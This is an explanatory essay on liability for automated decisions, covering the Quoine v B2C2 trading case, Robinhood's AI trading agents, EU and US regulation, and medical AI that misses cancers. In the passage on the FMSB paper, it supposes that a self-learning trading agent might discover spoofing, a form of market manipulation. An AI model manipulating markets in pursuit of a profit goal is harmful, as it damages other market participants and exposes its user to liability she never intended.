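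The best price available came from B2C2, a British trading firm. Its program normally set prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were ever too few orders for it to work. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The two programs made 13 trades at 10 bitcoin per ether or slightly less. B2C2 handed over about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the platform sold some 3,000 on its behalf without checking whether it could afford the trades. A simple check of the account balance before each trade would have prevented nearly all of Pulsar's loss.

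At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine's chief technical officer, strongly encouraged by Pulsar, cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account, and B2C2 sued.

### Whether Quoine could cancel

Under Quoine's terms of use, an order was "irreversible" once the platform had filled it. Quoine argued that this term bound only its customers. The court disagreed because nothing in the wording exempted the platform.

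Quoine also pointed to a risk statement it had put on its website four weeks earlier, saying it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the statement was never part of the contract, because Quoine had uploaded it without telling customers that their terms had changed. In any case, the majority thought the statement covered only prices that the system had calculated wrongly, and B2C2's program had quoted exactly the price that Boonen gave it. A broader reading would have let Quoine cancel any trade between its customers that it considered unreasonable.

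A platform can avoid most of this trouble by writing a clear cancellation rule and telling its customers about it. Quoine had no such rule, so it had to argue that the trades had never been valid contracts.

### How two programs make a contract

The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on older cases about machines to find that B2C2 and Pulsar could still have an agreement when nobody at either firm knew about the trades as they happened. The owner of an automatic car park makes an offer by setting the machine to take money, and a driver accepts by paying, even though no employee knows the driver is there. In a 2007 English case, an insurer was likewise bound by policies that software had issued within limits the insurer had set.

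By the same reasoning, B2C2 and the two customers had a contract as soon as one program accepted the other's offer. They had agreed to trade this way and accepted that they wouldn't know the terms beforehand.

### The argument about mistake

The law lets people out of some contracts made by mistake. If a shop advertises a $2,000 laptop for $20 and a buyer realises the price is an error, he can't hold the shop to it. Singapore law has two versions of the rule. At common law, the contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of law, a court can set the contract aside even if the other side only ought to have known, provided that side also behaved unconscionably.

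Both versions depend on what the other side knew, and B2C2's staff didn't know about the trades until the morning. Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange, where B2C2 would have seen that nobody would willingly pay 10 bitcoin. Four of the five judges called this artificial, because the traders had chosen to use programs to avoid having to meet.

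The majority looked instead at the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so its behaviour could be traced back to what he intended. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The majority also considered what he knew from then until the contract was made, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* points out. A firm that discovers a fault and keeps its program running to profit from it therefore can't rely on having been unaware of the fault when it wrote the code.

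The test therefore depends on whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake. Quoine's defence failed on the trial judge's findings. The judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had even lowered the price, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might come about.

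The majority also doubted that there had been a mistake of the right kind. They relied on an 1871 case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats, believing they were old. Such a buyer must keep the oats unless the seller knew that he thought the contract itself promised old ones. Pulsar was similarly mistaken about the circumstances, because it assumed that the platform would work properly, and not about the price, which both programs had produced.

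B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust. The amount of damages was left for another hearing. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to return the coins themselves, because the price of bitcoin had risen so much that returning them would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the two programs had made contracts and that the common law rule on mistake didn't fit, but thought equity should adapt, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Boonen's email showed that he had seen it as soon as he looked.

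His best point was that the majority's test is almost impossible to meet. It requires the programmer to have expected that a price could only ever be accepted by mistake, so the test is not met if he can imagine even one strange but genuine market in which someone might pay it. Ordinary mistake cases depend on the facts at the time of the deal, such as whether anything in the market could explain the price. Nothing could in this case, but the majority's test does not take that into account.

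The majority replied that the traders could have bargained for a right to review their trades but had not, and saw no reason for a court to add "another last look" at the terms, a phrase that fits the Barclays case well. A right to cancel a trade afterwards is valuable to whoever holds it, and if Quoine could cancel trades it thought abnormal, its customers could never be sure that a profitable trade would stand.

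Certainty also matters to people outside the trade. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance would have refused to cancel a trade if that harmed an innocent third party, but nobody had argued that it would here. In a faster market, very few trades might still be safe for a court to undo by the next morning.

On balance, the majority's result seems defensible because it put the loss on the company whose errors caused it and which could most easily have prevented it. But it also let B2C2 keep a windfall. Mance's test would have avoided that while making the law only slightly less certain, provided courts applied it only to errors as obvious as this one, where the price was 250 times the market rate. A price 8% above the market rate would not be easy to recognise as a mistake.

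### When the programmer can't foresee the price

The majority's reasoning works because a person chose the number 10. Suppose instead that a firm trains a program on past trades only to maximise profit. The program learns to quote absurd prices when few orders are left, because platforms sometimes force customers to buy at any price. Nobody at the firm intended this or knows about it. Under the majority's test, the forced buyers would probably lose because the programmer had no relevant knowledge, even though the firm profits from the kind of mistake the rule is meant to cover.

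The test would then favour firms that understand their software least. Two parts of the judgment limit this. The knowledge of whoever runs the program also counts, so a firm that spots the pattern in its trading records and keeps running the program is in a much weaker position. A court also treats deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it. Neither rule helps much against a firm that is honestly ignorant, although in equity a court could ask what the firm should have found out.

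The majority confined their rule to deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The boundary is not entirely clear, because a trained model that no longer learns can be deterministic, giving the same output for the same input every time, even when its maker can't predict what it will do in an unusual market. The majority's reasoning depends on whether someone could have foreseen the output, which determinism doesn't guarantee.

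Boonen was both the programmer and a director of the firm. If a firm rents its program from a supplier, or a customer lets an AI agent trade for her, the person who knows how the program sets its prices may not be a party to the contract. The judgment doesn't settle whether the supplier's knowledge would count against the customer. Mance's test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the program arrived at its price.

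### Proposals since the judgment

Law reformers have concentrated on the earlier question of who is making the offer when a program generates it. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, drew up the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) as a template that countries can adopt as legislation. In a working paper on the draft, UNCITRAL explained that an autonomous AI system's actions can be difficult to trace to the will of a particular party, which raises doubts about whether the resulting contracts are valid.

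Article 7 largely removes those doubts. The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL adds that an unexpected outcome is not enough reason to deny this, so a firm could not disown a trade merely because its learning program had acted unpredictably. Applying the article to B2C2 leads to the same result that the Singapore judges reached. It is harder to apply to Pulsar, because Quoine's software placed the order on Pulsar's behalf, and either of them might count as the user.

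A user may still be able to escape a contract attributed to them. Article 7 leaves in place other rules on the consequences of attribution, so a court could still apply the law of mistake. The Model Law deals with unexpected actions in a separate article. Kern, writing about AI in cross-border trade, notes that UNCITRAL's earlier texts did not address autonomous actions by AI, and asks whether the new one is a comprehensive framework.

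Businesses can also settle the matter in their own contracts, as the majority in Singapore said the traders could have done. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), drafted with UNCITRAL, provides standard terms for doing this. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. For a platform like Quoine, the most useful term would probably be a narrow one that fixes in advance how far a price must be from the market before the platform can cancel a trade, and how soon it must act. Traders would then know which trades were safe from cancellation, and nobody would have to work out what a programmer was thinking.

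## AI agents that trade for retail customers

B2C2's director typed in the price that the firm's program quoted, but a retail customer who lets an AI agent trade for her may choose little more than a goal, such as owning shares in small companies that supply the AI industry. She can leave the agent to pick the shares and place the orders. Robinhood began allowing this on 27 May 2026, with agents that run on outside models such as Claude and ChatGPT.

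Few Robinhood customers have tried it so far. The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents by early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in total. A Robinhood vice president said people were mostly experimenting, and some seemed to use the agent for research and placed few trades. In its second-quarter results, Robinhood counted nearly 100,000 customers with just over $100 million in these accounts, or a little over $1,000 each on average. The comparison site Finder gives a later count of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trades.

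### Connecting an agent

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer first needs an ordinary individual account in good standing. She pastes a Robinhood link into her AI app, which connects through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models use outside services. She then logs in, opens a separate "agentic" account and puts money into it.

The agent can trade only in that account, so a bad trade can't affect her other savings at Robinhood. But it can read the account numbers, balances and order history of all her Robinhood accounts, so a leak could expose all of that data. Robinhood warns that once her data reaches the AI company, that company's terms apply.

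Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools an agent can call, including one that simulates an order and returns any warnings, and another that places the order. The list doesn't require the agent to simulate an order before placing it. If the agent does run the simulation, it receives the warnings, and the customer may never learn of them. This could be an improvement on Citigroup's pop-up box, since software will read all 711 lines, but nobody can be sure that it will give the important line enough weight.

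At launch, agents could trade only shares. Finder reports that they can now trade options and cryptocurrency too, but can't place options orders that combine several contracts, which rules out the spreads that caused trouble at Webull. Customers need approval before trading options, a decision Robinhood once left largely to its bots. That approval is less useful when an agent picks the options, because a customer with ten years' experience may be approved easily and then leave the choice of trades to a model whose skill Robinhood doesn't check.

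Robinhood has since added agents that customers build inside its app, choosing from a menu of models. Webull also lets customers bring outside agents, and those agents can trade futures. Two other brokers, Public and SoFi, keep the AI inside their own apps.

### Trading without confirmation

When the Trade Approvals setting is on, the agent shows the customer each trade and waits for her answer, so it acts as decision support. When the setting is off, the agent places the order and she gets a notification on her phone afterwards, so each trade is an automated decision.

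Trade approval is on by default for agents built in the app, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. Finder reports that the setting is still being rolled out to customers who use outside agents. Customers without it can ask the agent to show them every order first, but this is a weaker safeguard because it works only if the agent follows the request. A setting on Robinhood's side could hold the order back even if the agent misunderstood or forgot the request.

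Robinhood had already built a more cautious product, its own AI assistant. Under an earlier version of the *Cortex Agreement*, which covers that product, the assistant could fill in an order ticket, but the customer had to tap the final button to submit the order.

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* gives the most detail on trading with approvals off. It covers employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, so customers' terms may differ. Testers could set up automations that ran as often as every minute and kept trading until the tester paused or deleted them. Switching approvals back on stopped new orders but didn't cancel orders Robinhood had already received. Testers also accepted that they might not see the prices and disclosures that normally appear before a trade, including those the law requires brokers to display. Robinhood disclaimed liability for this as far as the law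 allowed.

On the product page for customers, continuous and scheduled trading is still "coming soon" for in-app agents.

### Whose decision it is

Robinhood tells customers that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours." It accepts no responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions and expects the customer to check that the agent is working as intended. *Agents at the Gate*, a 2026 legal analysis on LexBlog, describes the company as explicit about this division of responsibility.

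In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. This is believable for an agent running on another company's servers, but harder to accept for the agents in Robinhood's own app, where the same disclaimer appears. Robinhood supplies the tools and interface for the agents in its app, and during the employee test it logged every prompt and action, partly to monitor compliance.

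Robinhood also promises in the announcement that if a trade looks wrong, support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. But a customer using an outside agent types her request into the AI company's app, and Robinhood may receive only the order. Robinhood doesn't explain how its staff would see the request. If she complains, the AI company may have only her request and Robinhood only the trade, so neither could give her a full account.

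Robinhood also offers customers a button that disconnects the agent immediately, but a customer has to be watching to know when to use it. The company's risk warning says that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

### One instruction, fifty purchases

Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into an agentic account and uses one of Robinhood's sample instructions: buy $100 of a certain stock every time its price drops by 2% or more in a day. She switches approvals off and goes to work. Her agent checks the price once a minute.

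At 10:00 the stock is down 2%, and it stays there all morning. The customer wanted one purchase, but the agent checks the price every minute and buys $100 of shares each time it finds the stock down 2%. At 10:49 it makes its fiftieth purchase and the account runs out of cash.

She owns the shares, so she hasn't lost $5,000. If the price then falls by another 10%, she loses $500, instead of the $10 she would have lost on the purchase she wanted. The table shows how far the error would have gone with each safeguard working alone.

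| Safeguard | Purchases made | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer must approve each trade, and refuses the second | 1 | $100 |
| Broker stops the agent after three identical purchases | 3 | $300 |
| Customer sees her phone just after 10:15 and disconnects the agent | 16 | $1,600 |
| Broker limits the size of each order to $1,000 | 50 | $5,000 |
| Exchange rejects orders far from the market price | 50 | $5,000 |

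The customer could have prevented the error more easily than anyone else, by adding "at most once a day" or leaving approvals on. Blaming her for the wording is a little harsh, though, because Robinhood suggested it.

The company that made the model could have trained it to ask what "every time" meant. With an outside agent, that company is also the only one sure to have a record of the conversation. But it doesn't know how much she meant to invest, and probably nobody there is watching her account. It could correct the model for all its users in the next version, but that wouldn't help her.

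Robinhood would receive 50 identical orders from one account in 50 minutes. The Market Access Rule requires brokers to have controls that reject apparent duplicates, but a filter meant to catch accidental repeats might let these through because many people invest a fixed sum at regular intervals. A daily spending cap would work better. Robinhood offers a spending limit on the credit card for agents that it launched on the same day, but the only trading limit in its announcement is the money in the account. A cautious customer could deposit $100 at a time, which is safe but gives up much of the convenience of an agent.

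The exchange, or the trading firm that fills the orders, could do almost nothing, because it receives small orders at a fair price, mixed in with everyone else's, and has no reason to refuse them.

If the customer isn't watching, Robinhood has the best chance of stopping the purchases. It is the last company in the chain that can see them as a series, and it can hold an order without understanding why the model sent it.

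### The European rules on trading algorithms

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, already expects trading firms to limit how many times an algorithm can repeat itself automatically. The outcome in the second row of the table came from such a limit. After Citigroup's mistaken basket set off a crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade checks. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) followed that review. The briefing isn't binding, and it is written for investment firms, while Robinhood offers its agentic accounts through its US broker. The briefing is still a useful guide to the supervision a professional firm has to provide.

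European firms must retest an algorithm after every material change. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when an update increases its algorithm's typical order size by more than 10%. Ten successive increases of 5% would not trigger a test, but orders would end up about 63% larger than those the firm last tested (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The firm could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it tested. The second update would then trigger a test, because orders would be 10.25% larger (1.05^2 = 1.1025).

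A retail customer's agent can drift in the same way. The AI company may update the model, or the customer may reword her instructions. In Robinhood's employee test, the agent also kept a memory of earlier conversations that influenced its later trades. ESMA says a firm should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a model or replacing an outside provider. Under Robinhood's terms, any retesting is left to the customer, and very few customers would know how to do it.

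ESMA also says that a firm trading with another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for meeting the rules. The firm must understand the algorithm well enough to oversee it, and its outsourcing contracts should let it suspend trading without the supplier's consent. When one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm must also comply with the rules. ESMA's example involves two firms, so the principle may not cover a retail customer's agent. If it did, a European broker that accepted orders from such agents could hardly say that it doesn't supervise or monitor them.

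An AI agent's trading would still count as algorithmic if the customer had to approve each order. ESMA rejects some firms' argument that their trading isn't algorithmic because a trader authorises every order, since a computer has still chosen the price, timing or quantity. Under UK data protection law, by contrast, a decision with meaningful human involvement isn't solely automated. ESMA's approach seems better suited to trading agents, because a customer may approve order after order without much thought. ESMA recommends that traders have to do something that takes some effort, such as retyping the order's details, to override a warning. Brokers could require the same of customers when an agent proposes an unusually large trade.

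The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Its list of high-risk systems doesn't include trading algorithms, although the EU reviews the list every year. A system that deals directly with the public may have to meet transparency requirements.

### The case that existing rules are enough

*AI in Trading* (February 2026), a paper by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), is based on discussions with the board's members. The FMSB is a private body through which banks, investors and other firms write standards for wholesale markets. Its members mostly use AI for small parts of a larger system, for example to forecast trading volumes or recommend where to send an order. People supervise these systems, and none is fully autonomous. As far as the FMSB knew, nobody was using generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, to trade directly.

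Three months later, Robinhood opened its accounts to that kind of AI. A customer who turns off trade approvals gives a model more freedom than the banks in the FMSB's review gave theirs, although with far less money at stake.

The FMSB sees no clear need at present for separate rules on AI. It argues that the risk depends on how complex a task is, not on the technique used, and that any legal line between AI and ordinary statistics would soon be out of date. It also relies on controls outside the model, such as limits on price, order size and losses, which block a bad order whether it came from a person, a fixed rule or a neural network. As models become harder to explain, the FMSB thinks firms should put less effort into interpreting them and more into monitoring their outputs.

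ESMA disagrees in part, because it wants firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The customer's 50 purchases partly support each side. A limit on repeat purchases would have stopped the agent even if nobody found out how it had interpreted "every time". But someone would have had to foresee that kind of error to set the limit, and a customer who wants her money back will need an explanation.

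The FMSB's conclusion isn't surprising, since it is an industry body whose members would have to pay to comply with new rules. Its argument is still sound for the firms it describes, but it is weaker for retail customers because it depends on having a professional firm to oversee the model. The FMSB wants every AI system to have one named person who owns the code and another who oversees its use, both with monitoring tools and the means to intervene. At Robinhood, the customer has to oversee the system's use herself. She has notifications and a disconnect button, but no risk department and nobody to take over while she sleeps.

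The FMSB also considers more autonomous trading agents that learn from their own results. It suggests that one might discover that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders get filled, which is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. The FMSB concedes that existing rules would leave it unclear how to test such agents and whether their controls were reasonably designed. Robinhood's employee testers took full responsibility for any manipulative trading by their agents, "regardless of whether you intended it." If customers' terms are similar, a customer who asked her agent only to make a profit could be held responsible for spoofing, even if she had never heard of it.

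### The Bank of England's doubts

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, is less confident about existing rules. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in June, Breeden (2026) argued that AI is changing finance quickly and that central banks must adapt fast. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying it is "unlikely to be realistic" to depend on a person checking everything agents do.

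Breeden's claim is plainly right for frequent trading. The US stock market is open for 390 minutes a day, so an agent that proposed a trade every minute would need 390 approvals. At 20 seconds each, the customer would spend more than two hours a day on them, and by the afternoon she would probably be approving everything without checking. But Breeden was talking about all the actions of all agents, and many retail customers need far fewer trades. Someone whose agent rebalances her savings twice a year can easily check a dozen trades each time. For customers in between, the broker could require approval only for trades that are large or unusual for that account.

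Computer Weekly quotes Breeden as saying that regulators "must keep asking" whether rules that apply equally to all technologies are still sufficient, but she did not say that existing rules have failed.

The Bank is also worried about agents that act alike. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on "herding", which could make a sell-off worse. If thousands of customers rely on the same few models, many agents may sell at the same moment in response to the same bad news, even if each customer has a sensible limit on her account. Robinhood's agents are too small a group to threaten the whole market. The $100 million they held in the summer was about a fourteenth of what Citigroup sold by mistake in 14 minutes. The agents could still move a small company's share price if enough of them chose the stock at once.

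### US regulators

In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA named AI agents as a new area of risk. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended. FINRA recommended that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and decide where they need human oversight. It may have been thinking mainly of agents that brokers run themselves. If the advice also covers customers' agents, it is hard to reconcile with Robinhood's statement that the company doesn't monitor them.

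Finder reports that in June a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked the SEC chair how the agency oversees agentic trading, and requested an answer by 31 July. The SEC could reduce much of the risk without settling whether AI needs its own rules. It could require any broker that accepts orders from customers' agents to offer approvals and a daily spending cap, and to enforce both on the broker's own systems, where a malfunctioning agent can't bypass them. This would not settle who should test the agents, since customers can't and Robinhood says it won't.

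## Who is liable when no person made the decision

Robinhood's terms make customers responsible for any money their AI agents lose, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan also makes clients responsible for an agent's losses. A patient whom software wrongly clears of cancer hasn't agreed to such terms, but she may still find it hard to get compensation from anyone.

A broker's or bank's licence comes with a duty to run adequate systems. A regulator can fine the firm for neglecting that duty without showing that a particular employee was careless or that a customer lost money. TD Securities, for example, paid a penalty for weak order limits although no accident was reported. Some fault is still required, because the Market Access Rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and a firm has a defence if such controls fail anyway. But the regulator looks for the fault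 in the firm's systems, so it makes little difference whether a person or a program made the decision.

In medicine, an injured patient usually has to sue and prove that someone was at fault or that a product was defective. Hospitals have regulators too, but an inspection doesn't pay for her treatment or replace her lost earnings.

### Who paid in each case

| Case | Who decided | Who bore the loss | Who was penalised | Who was compensated |
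|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM | Software, when it found every lesion benign | Patients with missed cancers | Nobody reported | Nobody reported |
| nH Predict | Disputed: software or physicians | Patients who paid for their own care or went without | Nobody so far | Nobody so far in the lawsuit, where a contract claim is pending |
| Robinhood's options approvals | Software, with limited oversight | Customers who should have been refused | Robinhood, $57 million for all its failings | Other customers, mainly for outages and false information |
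| Knight Capital | Software | Knight, over $460 million | Knight, $12 million | Nobody, as the loss was Knight's own |
| Citigroup | A trader who overrode warnings | Citigroup, $48 million, and probably investors who sold during the fall | Citigroup, about £61.6 million | Nobody reported |
| Barclays | Software applying the bank's rule | Clients whose orders it rejected | Barclays, $150 million | Clients, $50 million before legal fees |
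| Quoine | Two trading programs | B2C2, once Quoine reversed the trades | Nobody reported | B2C2 won its contract claim, with damages still to be set |

In the table, regulators penalized only financial firms, though Barclays also had to dismiss a manager. Very little of the penalty money reached the people who had lost out. Barclays paid New York's regulator three times what it later paid its clients, who had to sue. Financial regulation is therefore much better at holding firms responsible for their software than at compensating their customers.

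Hospitals could not copy this system unchanged, because a fine on an NHS hospital comes out of the budget for treating patients, whereas Citigroup's shareholders bear the cost of its fines.

### A missed melanoma

Suppose that in January 2027 a family doctor refers a 58-year-old woman to an English hospital with a mole on her back. Software labels the mole benign, no dermatologist looks at the photographs, and the hospital discharges her by letter. The mole grows. In November she goes back to her doctor, and a biopsy finds a melanoma that has spread to a lymph node. She now needs a larger operation and a year of drug treatment. (The patient and her hospital are invented.)

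Her most obvious claim is in negligence. She has to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, that their conduct fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused her injury. Software can't be careless in law, so a court has to look at the people behind it, as the Singapore judges did when they asked what B2C2's programmer knew.

The missed cancer doesn't prove negligence by itself. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes between understandable and negligent failures to spot an abnormality on a scan, and notes that the difference is hard to explain to jurors once someone has shown them where to look. English judges decide these claims without a jury, but hindsight can affect them too, because everyone who examines the January photograph after the biopsy knows what it shows.

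### The claim against the clinician

A consultant dermatologist set up the pathway and recommended dropping the second read. English courts usually accept that a doctor met the standard of care if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their view withstands logical scrutiny. He can cite NICE's conditional approval, NHS England's advice on moving to autonomous use, and other hospitals that work without a second read. The patient would need more specific evidence, such as proof that he knew the software had missed several melanomas and did nothing.

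It is also less certain that he owed a duty to a patient he never met. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, explain that the doctor who makes the final decision is the easiest person to sue, because a claim against someone further up the chain needs more proof that their conduct caused the injury. An automated pathway has no such doctor, so any claim must be against someone further up the chain.

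Bevan Brittan (2025), a law firm writing about DERM, argues that it would be unfair to hold individual clinicians responsible once they have been taken out of the decision. That seems right for dermatologists who had no part in the pathway, but it is less convincing for the one who designed it, since he chose how much checking there would be.

### The claim against the hospital

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Patients rely on this because a hospital can afford damages that a doctor might not be able to pay. But the patient first has to identify a negligent employee, which she might be able to do if, for example, a photographer took a picture of the wrong mole. If everyone followed the procedure, she can't get damages this way.

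Her better claim is probably that the hospital itself ran an unsafe system. She could look for evidence that staff left her skin type blank, that nobody checked a sample of the discharged cases, or that the hospital never sent the six-month text that Schofield calls essential. This kind of claim is the closest medical law comes to how financial regulators treat firms, but she has to gather the evidence and pay for the experts, whereas FINRA can demand a broker's records before anyone has complained.

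She must then prove that the failure changed what happened to her. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected a claim by a man whose doctor had wrongly told him that a cancerous lump was harmless. The delay had cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment, he had not proved that the delay prevented a cure. The patient with the mole has a stronger case, because doctors can usually cure a melanoma they catch early, and she can already point to the larger operation as harm.

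The same rule could still defeat her argument that the hospital should have kept the second read. Suppose second readers catch four in ten of the melanomas that the software misses (an invented figure). If that average were the only evidence, she would lose on this point, because a second reader would probably not have caught hers. Ten patients in her position would all lose, although a second read would have helped four of them. To show that a second reader would probably have caught her melanoma, she needs an expert to testify that most dermatologists would have been worried by her particular photograph.

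A hospital could also face claims for not using software. Bevan Brittan expects patients to argue one day that AI would have found their cancer sooner. A court would probably consider how many hospitals used the tool, what the professional bodies advised, how likely and how serious the harm was, and what the tool cost. A hospital would be in a stronger position, whether or not it adopted the tool, if it had weighed these points first and written down its reasons.

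### The claim against the developer

A patient who brings a product liability claim has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. Lawton and colleagues describe serious obstacles to such a claim in England under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product. Courts judge a product's safety as of the time it was supplied, so they disregard later updates. A producer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available then.

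Even without those obstacles, it isn't clear that the software was defective. A tool with a sensitivity of 97% misses three in every 100 cancers when it works as its maker said it would. The developer would argue that hers was one of those three. She would have to show that the tool did worse than patients were entitled to expect, for example because an update had made it less accurate on moles like hers.

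If the hospital pays her, it can try to recover some of the money from the developer, but the contract between them may rule this out.

The patient could therefore lose all three claims even though everyone agrees that the software was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* suggests a no-fault alternative, in which a legislature could fund compensation with a small fee for each patient an algorithm assesses. This would avoid arguments about what caused an error. In the earlier example of 10,000 referrals, the software cleared 6,974 people, 18 of whom had cancer. If two of the 18 were seriously harmed and each received £100,000 (both figures are invented), the fee would be about £29 per discharge. That is more than the £17 the company charges for a second read, although a second read would not catch every cancer.

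A no-fault scheme would pay patients like her quickly, but hospitals and developers would have less reason to prevent mistakes if they all paid the same fee. Charging more for products with a worse record of missed cancers would partly solve this.

### The same claim in the EU

The patient would have a better case against the developer in an EU country. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU countries have until 9 December to write it into national law. Germany's parliament gave its bill a first reading in March, and the law is planned to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany*. The UK has left the EU and doesn't have to adopt the directive.

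| | England, under the 1987 Act | EU, under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software without hardware a product? | Apparently not | Yes |
| When does a court judge its safety? | When it was supplied | Up to the point when the maker gives up control of it |
| Do updates count? | No | Yes, and so does a failure to supply a necessary safety update |
| Who proves the defect? | The patient | The patient, but a court can sometimes presume it |

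If the patient's claim is plausible, a court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. A wrong label on a borderline mole is probably not an obvious malfunction. But the court must also presume a defect if the patient can show that one is likely and would find it excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is so complex. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

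The directive also helps her answer the argument that a 97% tool will always miss some cancers. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, a court must take into account any failure to do so. That failure is only one of several factors, so not every missed cancer means the tool was defective.

The developer can't limit its liability to the patient by contract, or reduce it by blaming the hospital. It can ask for a reduction if she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a bleeding mole for months.

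The new law offers almost nothing to customers who lose money on trades, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not for money the agent loses. A family that paid for nursing care after a wrong forecast would face the same problem unless the patient's health also suffered. These people still have to rely on contract or negligence claims, or on a financial regulator.

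### What US courts have done

In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, in medicine and elsewhere. Very few involved AI.

In one group of cases, faulty software for managing care or equipment harmed a patient. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a drug-ordering program had a confusing screen, and doctors believed they had scheduled medication when they had not. The court upheld the claim that the design was defective. Patients have also sued hospitals for failing to maintain such software, as in *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, where the hospital had allegedly failed to update a surgical microscope.

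Another group of cases arose when doctors relied on software to make a medical decision. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The claim against the physicians could go to trial because they had allegedly failed to scrutinise the result. The court dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence gave physicians the final decision.

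The remaining group involved software inside medical devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a fatal dose of morphine. Patients in such cases who sue the manufacturer instead often lose because showing that the software failed is not enough, and they can't identify a specific design flaw.

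*Sampson* is the closest of these cases to an automated discharge, and it suggests that the developer of an autonomous tool would be more exposed to liability. A company that sells software to replace the physician's review can hardly argue that a physician made the final decision. At least one developer, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for injuries caused by its software, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor.

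Mello and Guha think hospitals can demand similar terms from other suppliers because many developers are competing for their business. A contract could require the developer to pay for errors in the software's output and the hospital to pay for misusing the software. The patient would benefit only indirectly, though agreeing on this split in advance might make the developer and the hospital more willing to settle the patient's claim.

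### Whether clinicians absorb the blame

Most medical AI still leaves the final decision to a clinician. Lawton and colleagues argue that this makes the clinician a "liability sink", someone who can draw liability away from the companies and managers who control the software. In their example, a program recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The doctor can accept or ignore the advice, but she may not know that the program is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If she accepts bad advice, she is the one the patient will sue.

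Lawton and colleagues compare her with the driver of a partly automated car. They write that in many Tesla crashes, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. The driver had no time to react but would probably be liable under UK law.

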